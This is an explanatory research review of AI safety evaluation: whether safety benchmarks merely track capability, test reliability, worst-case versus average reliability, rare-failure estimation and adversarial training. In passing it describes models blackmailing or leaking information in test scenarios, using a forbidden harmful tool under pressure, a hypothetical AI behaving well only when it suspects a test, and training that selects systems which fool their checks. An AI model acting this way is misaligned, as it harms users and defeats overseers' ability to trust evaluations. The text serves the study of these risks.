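Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the relation between safety scores and capability also differs between real developers. They measured capability by combining scores on MMLU and the science test GPQA. For safety, they tested how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios, and how well the models resisted three kinds of jailbreak. The table shows each safety score's rank correlation with capability for each of the six developers with at least four models.

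| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| All models tested | +0.34 | −0.16 | 41 and 40 |

Each developer's correlation rests on very few models. If capability and safety were unrelated, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least one of the three developers with four models would show a perfect correlation, positive or negative. The differences between developers are harder to attribute to chance. Among models of similar capability, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaking, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Something other than measured capability must account for most of that gap. Safety training is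 an obvious candidate, but the data cannot confirm it.

Adam Khoja, a co-author of *Safetywashing*, accepted much of the commenter's objection, agreeing that the correlations do not show causation and that they depend on the choice of models and capability tests. Khoja thought the method makes most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even for models from one family, but still considered correlations a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

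Base models have had no safety training, so it cannot explain a correlation among them. Ren and colleagues analyzed these models separately and found that most of their results did not change markedly. On MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, the correlation with capability was 78.7% for chat models and 64.2% for base models. For tests like this, safety training can explain only part of the correlation. It is a more plausible explanation for a correlation between capability and refusal, which developers teach directly.

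### A property can matter for safety and still rise with capability

A driverless car that recognises pedestrians more reliably will hit fewer of them, whether the improvement comes from a safety team or from a larger network. The correlation with capability is therefore no reason to think that pedestrian recognition is unimportant. Ren and his co-authors reply that their advice concerns only where to direct scarce safety effort. They apply it to scores that researchers are trying to raise, not to diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold.

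This is a reasonable reply if capability will improve the score by a lot. A rank correlation cannot show whether it will, because it uses only the order of the models. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, have safety scores of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the most capable model scores only 4 points higher than the least capable. A new training method that raised the weakest model from 20 to 60 would add 40 points, ten times that difference.

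Another commenter on the post, who writes as nostalgebraist, suggested that the slope might be a better guide to safetywashing. For a straight-line fit, the slope is

$$\beta = r\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_G}$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation, $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the safety scores and $\sigma_G$ is the spread of capability. If the five models are evenly spaced in capability, their slope is about 1.4 points for each standard deviation of capability. If their scores were 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the correlation would still be 1, but the slope would be about 28.

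Khoja agreed that a benchmark with a high correlation and a low slope may not be very vulnerable to safetywashing, since the effect of a good safety method would stand out. The slope is also needed to calculate differential progress as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022, because they subtract the safety gain that a given rise in capability normally brings. Researchers who report only a correlation therefore leave out a number needed for that calculation.

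### A low correlation can come from a poor test

*Safetywashing* recommends designing benchmarks that correlate less with capability, but it concedes that a low correlation does not necessarily indicate anything about a benchmark's quality. A test that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero and would be useless.

Less extreme noise also weakens a correlation. If $R_S$ and $R_G$ are the reliabilities of the safety and capability scores, meaning how closely repeated measurements would agree, then

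$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_S R_G}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the capability score is perfectly reliable, but the safety score has a reliability of only 0.25. The observed correlation would then be 0.4, the cutoff *Safetywashing* uses for a low correlation. A more reliable version of the same test, with more questions, could raise the observed correlation well above that cutoff.

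Wang and colleagues checked for this by splitting each test's questions in half and comparing the results. For most of their tests, the estimated reliability was at least 0.96, so an unlucky choice of questions probably does not explain their findings. The exception was the score for avoiding blackmail and leaking, at 0.70.

A reliable test can still reward the wrong behaviour. R-Judge gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

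$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.69$$

Five of the 21 real models tested scored lower than that, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

The same answers can also give a high or low correlation with capability, depending on the metric used to score them. The table compares four metrics across 20 models. Specificity is the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

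| Metric | Score for always answering "unsafe" | Score for always answering "safe" | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.69 | 0 | +0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.71 |
| Recall | 1 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Specificity | 0 | 1 | +0.16 |

For the task of telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, the better measure of safety is also more strongly correlated with capability. Choosing the metric least related to capability would mean choosing specificity, which gives a perfect score to a model that never raises an alarm. Balanced accuracy is much harder to cheat, but it correlates strongly with MMLU, probably because the task takes knowledge and reasoning.

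A weak model can also look safe because it fails to complete harmful tasks. AgentHarm tests AI agents on harmful tasks that take several steps, and its score counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that completed all three main tests, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. It was close to the bottom on GPQA, and it labeled only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Some of its apparent safety on AgentHarm may come from failing to complete the tasks. A benchmark scored this way can have a low or negative correlation with capability even if more capable models attempt harmful tasks no more often.

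### Comparing methods is different from comparing models

A score that mostly reflects capability when researchers compare different models can still be a good measure of a safety method tested on a single model. For example, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, the average squared error of a model's confidence, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models and 98.5% across image classifiers. But they accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare calibration methods on one model.

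The reason is that the score has two parts. For a model that gives every answer the same confidence $c$ and is right a share $p$ of the time, it equals

$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and always 90% confident has a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, where lower is better. The first term is calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. Reducing the model's confidence to 80% removes the calibration error and lowers the score to 0.16. A different model that is right 90% of the time and always 100% confident scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. It has the same calibration error as the first model had originally, but it still scores better than the recalibrated model because it is more accurate.

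The correlation across models is therefore a good reason not to rank companies' models by Brier score. But it does not cast doubt on the improvement from 0.17 to 0.16, which came from better calibration alone, or on gains from methods that detect unfamiliar images without changing the classifier. Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions will last. That is a good argument for reporting calibration error separately, but it does not invalidate gains already measured on a fixed model.

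### Correlations from a few models are unstable

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how well a model recognised safe records in R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm. They had at first seemed to find a trade-off between the two safety tests, because in a comparison of seven models, those better at recognising safe records tended to do worse on AgentHarm (−0.64).

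The first result, a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, was weak evidence. Its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.94 to 0.22. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation across all 18 models was also sensitive to which developers were included, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time was left out.

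The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking also weakened as the sample grew. It was −0.44 with the original 21 models, −0.16 after the researchers added 19 newer ones, and +0.07 among the newer models alone. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero, so these results don't establish that developers fixed a tendency for more capable models to behave worse. Wang and colleagues also planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, and they treat all their analyses as exploratory.

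Strong correlations are much less fragile than weak ones. Ren and colleagues reported a correlation of 81.5% between capability and ANLI across 26 chat models, with a confidence interval of roughly 62% to 91%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because related models are not independent observations, but chance is still a poor explanation for such a strong correlation. Chance more plausibly explains small differences between benchmarks, such as correlations of 35% and 45%.

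### Do tests of the same property agree?

Social scientists judge whether a test measures what its name suggests by looking at its correlations with other tests. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with others meant to measure the same property, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different properties. A safety test that ranks models almost exactly as a capability test does has poor discriminant validity, which is the problem *Safetywashing* tested for. But a good safety test must also agree with other tests of the same safety property, so low agreement with capability tests is not enough.

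Some safety tests agree with each other. After Wang and colleagues removed the part of each score that capability predicts, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. This is reassuring because both measure willingness to help with harm, but the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by the property each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, then dropped four that hardly separated the models and four with formatting problems, which left 48. Benchmarks for the same capability mostly ranked models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks with the same stated aim often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between such benchmarks were often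 close to zero or negative.

A low correlation between capability and one refusal test is therefore weak evidence about refusal in general, because another refusal test may rank the same models quite differently. Desai and colleagues also repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024, and their results held, so the pattern is not just a product of mixing old and new models.

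Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, some require an exact answer, and others use a language model to judge a free response. Whether two benchmarks shared a format predicted their agreement about twice as strongly as whether they shared a stated aim. For instance, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the refusal tests that used free responses. Many standard capability tests are multiple-choice, so part of a safety test's correlation with capability may come from its format.

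Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, the bias benchmark that Google DeepMind reported for its Gemma models, agreed more with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Both comparisons suggest that BBQ accuracy is a poor measure of bias. In one ambiguous question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

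Tests can be sound even if they agree only weakly, as Desai and colleagues point out. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another. Refusal may likewise consist of several separate behaviors, such as refusing requests about weapons and recognizing harmful requests that are cleverly disguised. In that case, each test could be sound, but one number could not represent them all.

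Names can mislead in the other direction too. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice models give to people with few real options, such as refugees without papers. Between two Claude models, its Capability score rose by 24% while the safety of the advice did not improve. Because that score measures whether the user could follow the advice, the result doesn't show that safety is independent of general capability.

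### What needs an experiment

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) reported both a correlation and an experiment, and the experiment is much more informative. The study gave 12 models simulated jobs with two tools. One was safe but always returned an error. The other worked but was harmful, and the instructions explicitly warned against using it. The study measured how often a model eventually used the harmful tool.

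The correlation with general capability, which Sehwag and colleagues measured by users' votes in a public comparison of chatbots, was about 0.10. They concluded that capability is largely separate from this kind of safety. With 12 models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so a fairly strong relation in either direction is still possible. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a positive correlation means that more capable models were safer or less safe.

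The experiment changed the situation while keeping the models the same. Without pressure, the models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. When messages added growing pressure, such as deadlines or threatened budgets, the figure rose to 46.9%. Neither capability nor past safety training can explain the increase, since neither changed. Part of the increase may come from the models having more chances to use the tool, because a run with pressure could last up to 13 times as long. Another comparison avoids that problem by giving the harmful tool an innocent name while keeping its function and warning the same. This raised OpenAI o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%.

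These comparisons show what makes a given model less safe, but not how greater capability affects safety. To measure that effect, researchers would have to vary capability and safety training separately. For example, a developer could train a small and a large model, each with and without a new safety method, and get safety scores like the invented ones below.

| | Without the method | With the method |
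|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 50 |
| Large model | 25 | 70 |

If the developer had released only the small model without the method and the large model with it, the public would see safety rise with capability, from 20 to 70. Across all four results, size alone adds 5 points, the method alone adds 30, and combining them adds another 15. Ren and colleagues hope for techniques like this, whose benefit grows with scale.

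A correlation across public models cannot separate these effects. It can show that a higher score is poor evidence of safety work, because a buyer could get one just by choosing a more capable model. Testing whether a method improved safety requires an experiment. The developer in this example could run one on the small model by training it twice, once with the method and once without. Testing whether the benefit survives at full scale would mean doing the same with the large model, which few organisations can afford.

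## Average reliability and worst-case reliability as safety targets

Even a careful experiment on a safety method has to compare scores, and most robustness scores are averages. An average can improve while the most harmful failures stay as common as before. Some researchers therefore judge safety by how a system behaves on the worst inputs it might receive. Others doubt that anyone can guarantee good behaviour on those inputs, or that the usual tests resemble what real attackers do.

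### Expected loss, maximum loss and rare failures

Let $L(x)$ be the loss, or harm, that results when a system receives input $x$. Average-case reliability is about the expected loss over the distribution $D$ of inputs in use, and worst-case reliability is about the largest loss over a set $S$ of permitted inputs:

$$R_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)], \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in S} L(x)$$

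Between the two is the probability of a rare failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write it as

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output and $C$ equals 1 if that output is of the unacceptable kind. This probability depends on how often each input occurs, as an average does, but it leaves out ordinary mistakes.

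The invented example below compares two driving systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors, each costing 1 | 2% of trips | 1% of trips |
| Crashes, each costing 1,000 | None | 1 trip in a million |
| Expected loss per trip | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Maximum loss | 1 | 1,000 |

System B has the lower average loss, although only B ever crashes.

If $S$ includes every input that can occur, the average loss cannot exceed the maximum. A system that is acceptable in the worst case is therefore acceptable on average, but the reverse doesn't hold.

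### What the standard benchmarks average over

Nearly all the standard robustness benchmarks report averages.

| Score | What it averages over | Worst-case element |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C error | Pictures, kinds of corruption and severities | None |
| ImageNetV2 accuracy | Pictures | None |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | Pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong | None for later models |
| Detection AUROC | Pairs of familiar and unfamiliar pictures | None |
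| Resistance to a fixed list of jailbreaks | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | None |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | Pictures | The most damaging small change that the attack finds for each picture |

PGD accuracy combines average and worst-case reliability, since it averages worst-case results over many pictures. Scoring each classifier only by its worst result on the whole test would be useless for ranking, because every model that gets at least one picture wrong would have the same score.

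### Nines of reliability and a million operations

Percentages are awkward for very reliable systems, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend counting nines. A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines of reliability. A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine divides the failure rate by ten. The best ImageNet classifier of 2022, with 91% accuracy, had just over one.

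Most products need only be reliable enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks are different, because nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe. In a simple model where such catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate, adding one more nine of reliability, such as by cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% a year, makes civilisation last ten times longer on average, 1,000 years instead of 100. But this assumes that nothing else threatens civilisation. With a separate risk of 1% a year, the same improvement would lengthen the average only from 50 years to about 91.

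Heavy use also raises the number of nines a system needs. Critch imagined AI-related operations that happen a million times, which he considered a modest number given the world's population. Suppose that a single bad outcome would be intolerable. To be 55% sure that all the operations are safe, the required probability $p$ for each one satisfies

$$p^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.55, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.55^{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9999994$$

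That is 99.99994%, or about 6.2 nines. Being 99% sure would take eight nines. A system with three nines, or 99.9% reliability, would fail about 1,000 times.

The operations don't have to be independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier operations succeeding. If they all use the same model, earlier successes are a reason to trust the next operation more. The 99.99994% is then an average over all the operations.

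Critch also asked how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times when it has been safe the first thousand times. The thousand successes are very weak evidence. If the true failure rate is $q$, a random test of $n$ inputs contains no failures with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

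| Inputs tested without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 30 |
| 5 million | 0.00006% | 0.6 |

Only the test with 5 million inputs supports the reliability in Critch's calculation. Even that test is informative only if its inputs come from the same distribution as those in use, and Critch asked about a setting that changes over time. He thought such questions made robustness research educational, though he rated its direct value for existential safety low.

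### An attempt to train out rare failures

In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), Christiano distinguished catastrophes, events nobody would accept even once, from ordinary poor performance. One of his examples is a driverless car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He proposed measuring both the probability that a system causes a catastrophe and the reward it earns if none occurs.

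In principle, a developer could search every possible situation for catastrophes, train the system on each one and repeat until none remained. The search would take exponentially long, so Christiano suggested training an adversary, a second AI model that looks for catastrophes. He did not think this would be enough on its own.

He later proposed the project that became *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), an experiment at the safety lab Redwood Research. Daniel Ziegler explained the reasoning on the AXRP podcast, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Following Christiano, Ziegler divided the alignment problem into the difficulty of judging an AI system's actions and the need to avoid catastrophes. The team worked on the second part, using a harmless stand-in for catastrophes.

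A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The new sentence counted as a "catastrophe" if it described a character being injured. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely each proposed sentence was to describe an injury and blocked those that scored too high. The classifier failed when it let an injury through.

The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the failures. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, then GPT-3 paraphrased them, and finally contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. In one story that fooled the original classifier, a character insists on being fine, although a friend points out that the character has only one hand left.

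| Measure | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The random test measured average reliability on 100,033 story excerpts and showed no improvement. With only two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large change could go unnoticed. The attacks showed a clear gain. The classifiers all had the same design and the same number of training examples, so a larger model or more data can't explain the gain, which makes it differential progress.

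However, the time a contractor needs to find a failure doesn't measure how often the classifier fails. When the researchers did their own attacks on the classifiers, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. Attacks on the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that the remaining weaknesses were already present in the earlier classifiers and that training had missed them.

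The low miss rate also depended on a very cautious classifier, which blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts. This barely affected the quality of the stories, since the language model could try another sentence. Such caution would be a much bigger problem in a system that can't discard a quarter of its decisions, such as a driverless car in traffic.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

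If a failure is much rarer than one in $n$, a random test of $n$ inputs will almost always find none. As Wu and Hilton point out, such a test cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. They looked for better ways to estimate how often a language model would output a particular token, using three small models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of code. The true rates, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

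One approach, importance sampling, deliberately tests the most suspicious inputs and then corrects for their rarity. Suppose one input in a million is of a suspicious type, but a tester makes half of a 1,000-input test suspicious. Each suspicious input is then 500,000 times more common in the test than in use. If 50 of them cause failures, the estimated failure rate in use is

$$\frac{50}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{500{,}000} = 10^{-7}$$

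or one in 10 million. The method works well only if the tester can find inputs that cause the failure.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such inputs. Its better version records a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. The weakness is that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

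Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than the other approach, and both beat random sampling. These results are a first step, because the study covered only single-token outputs, while a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

A method that doesn't depend on finding failures would still be useful. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) considers an AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Testers might never catch it misbehaving, but its internal activity could reveal some chance that it will. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$ if the features are independent, but 1 in 100 if they always occur together. Such estimates therefore depend heavily on what the researcher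 assumes about independence. The center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

The best method also depends on which errors matter most. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes this asymmetry adjustable and allows estimates of exactly zero, which the earlier formula can't handle. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

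Parulekar and Liu also developed a method that approaches a rare event in stages. If one internal state in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat activation extrapolation on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is useful when checking for catastrophic risks, where a false alarm does less damage than a missed danger.

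Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-size Claude models at Anthropic. They used the fact that a model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses almost every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, and use it to define three risks:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ requests.
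- Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each request gets one answer, or $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$.

Aggregate risk, the counterpart of Critch's calculation, is the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests. If each of a million requests independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the aggregate risk is 63%.

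To forecast the worst-query risk, the researchers extrapolated the pattern among the ten riskiest requests in a small test. Suppose the worst request has an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ in a set of 100 and $10^{-3}$ in a set of 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase in requests also multiplies it by three-quarters. The forecast is then $10^{-2.25}$, or about 1 in 180, for 10,000 requests, and about 1 in 50 for 100,000.

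The main tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. It assumes that requests after deployment resemble the test requests and that attackers don't learn from failed attempts.

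### When another system searches for the errors

Errors that are rare among random inputs can become common when another system chooses the inputs. Suppose an AI model scores plans, and for one plan in a million it mistakenly gives a harmful plan a higher score than any good one. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never pick a harmful one for this reason. An optimiser that considers $N$ random plans and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick such a plan with probability

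$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

If a scorer misjudges one plan in a million, the chance that a random search encounters at least one error is 0.1% for 1,000 plans, 63% for a million and 99.995% for 10 million. The scorer's average accuracy is the same however many plans are searched. A search that uses information about the scorer, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does, could find an error much faster.

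This matters because developers often train one AI model to get high scores from another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* divides such arrangements into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. FAR.AI's researchers judged the risk of exploitation to be high in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the main system is rewarded for whatever the helper scores highly. They considered it safer to train the main system to imitate people, since it then gains little by fooling a helper. A helper that only checks the finished system is also less likely to be exploited, because the system isn't trained against it. But if developers change the training whenever a check fails, they may gradually select for systems that fool the check.

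Hendrycks and his co-author draw the hopeful conclusion from the same argument that if a scorer is hard enough to game, an optimiser's best option may be to do what the scorer is meant to reward. The FAR.AI researchers were more interested in alignment methods that tolerate flawed helpers, which they considered more neglected than robustness and possibly achievable.

The argument doesn't justify assuming the worst everywhere. In *Worst-Case Thinking in AI Alignment*, Buck Shlegeris, who also worked on the Redwood experiment, distinguishes being optimised against from choosing among options that happen to be mostly bad. If half of the AI systems a training process might produce are safe, and the process doesn't favour the unsafe ones, the chance of getting a safe system is 50%. The proportion of safe options matters much less against an intelligent opponent, because the opponent will look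 for the unsafe ones.

### Do small pixel changes resemble real attacks?

Image researchers usually limit the permitted set $S$ to tiny pixel changes, but real attackers seldom face that limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most papers on defences against such changes studied "toy games" unconnected to any specific security problem.

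In one of their examples, a person illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright detector. The streamer can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen, because viewers will accept obvious changes as long as they can enjoy the fight. A detector that resists only invisible changes may do nothing to stop this.

Other attackers have different limits. An advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant may need to sound innocent, but it doesn't need to resemble any particular recording. Malicious software must still work after its author disguises it, and in some cases an attacker can submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who claim a security benefit to describe at least one realistic attacker who fits their rules. Reporting a good PGD score isn't enough to meet that request. FAR.AI's researchers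 also cite evidence that defending a model against one kind of change can weaken it against another.

Gilmer and colleagues limited their criticism to work with a security motive, and the optimiser argument gives a different reason to study pixel changes. They note that adversarial examples are an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target. However, an optimiser that can write any plan isn't limited to small changes either. Hendrycks and his co-author accept that future threats will be broader and want models to resist many kinds of attack. They defend research on images mainly because the attacks there are unusually powerful. It is uncertain how well the lessons carry over to text, and they write that little knowledge seemed to have passed between the two fields by 2022.

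### Are worst-case guarantees attainable?

A mathematical guarantee is possible if the permitted changes are small enough. FAR.AI's researchers report that the leading defence of this kind in 2022 could certify correct answers for 77.8% of ImageNet pictures under a very tight limit on the attacker's changes. Tripling the limit reduced this to 54.6%, even though people still could not see the changes. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for everything a person might type to a chatbot. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider total reliability impossible for any real-world system.

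One commenter on Shlegeris's post objected more generally that worst-case assumptions usually make machine learning problems impossible, because no learning method does well on every possible kind of data. The commenter added that even the best worst-case solution may be unacceptably bad. The commenter expected that the techniques of the time could not make language models fully robust, but supported Redwood's project because researchers would learn something from the attempt.

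Another commenter replied that the answer depends on the goal. No system can make good predictions in every situation, but it is sensible to want a robot that never deliberately murders its owner. Christiano's definition of a catastrophe narrows the goal similarly, since a driverless car may take a wrong turn or brake for a plastic bag without causing one. His approach assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe in every situation, which is a strong assumption if catastrophe depends on outcomes the system can't control. To make it more reasonable, he counts a case as a catastrophe only if the system made a terrible decision in circumstances it should have been able to handle.

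A percentile is a more modest target. Engineers who run large websites often measure the delay that 99% of requests stay below, which accounts for bad cases without requiring a guarantee for the very worst. A percentile would also suit an AI system whose rarest errors are tolerable, but it would not reflect a catastrophe that occurs once in a million uses.

Ordinary errors, which happen without an attacker, probably still cause most of the harm from AI mistakes today. The tumour classifiers that fell to chance accuracy on another hospital's slides failed on routine images, and higher average accuracy on those slides would mean fewer missed cancers. If a system makes an ordinary error in 1% of uses and a catastrophic error in one use in a million, the catastrophic errors do more total harm only if each is more than 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary one. That is unlikely for a program that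 sorts holiday photographs, but easy to imagine for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

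## Whether more capable models fail less in the worst case

Greater capability has reduced ordinary errors much more reliably than the failures an attacker can cause. Go programs that are superhuman in normal play still lose to weak opponents trained to exploit them. Larger language models are not consistently harder to attack unless developers also train them to resist. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, AI agents have become more reliable, but more slowly than they have become more capable.

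### The cost of robustness in image classifiers

Ordinary training gives an image classifier little or no resistance to small, deliberate changes to an image, however accurate the classifier is. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy in percent and the permitted change in steps of pixel brightness.

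| Permitted change | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 92.2 | 1.0 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| 4 steps | 92.2 | 0.1 | 86.5 | 57.8 |
| 8 steps | 92.2 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 |

Every row used the same model design and image source, so adversarial training accounts for practically all of the robustness. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points at the smallest limit and 12.6 at the largest.

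On some tasks this cost is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved it for an artificial task with two categories. Each input contains one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and a great many weak clues, each barely better than a coin toss. The average of the weak clues is right more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on them. But an attacker who shifts every weak clue slightly can make their average point to the wrong category, while such a small shift can't reverse the strong clue. If the strong clue is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

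$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate gets at most 19% of attacked inputs right. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. This conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the task itself, so more training data would not remove it.

It is uncertain how closely real photographs resemble this task. People recognise objects well and ignore tiny changes to pixels, which suggests a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use faint patterns that people overlook.

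Among ordinary networks, greater accuracy may have made attacks easier. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes a change about two-thirds smaller than fooling one with 60%. The paper suggests that a network must be sensitive to fine detail to distinguish similar breeds of dog, and that this sensitivity makes it easier to fool.

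Better methods reduced the cost. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

Natural error covers pictures the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error covers pictures it gets right but that a permitted change could push into another category. The TRADES training method has a setting that controls how much weight training gives to reducing boundary error.

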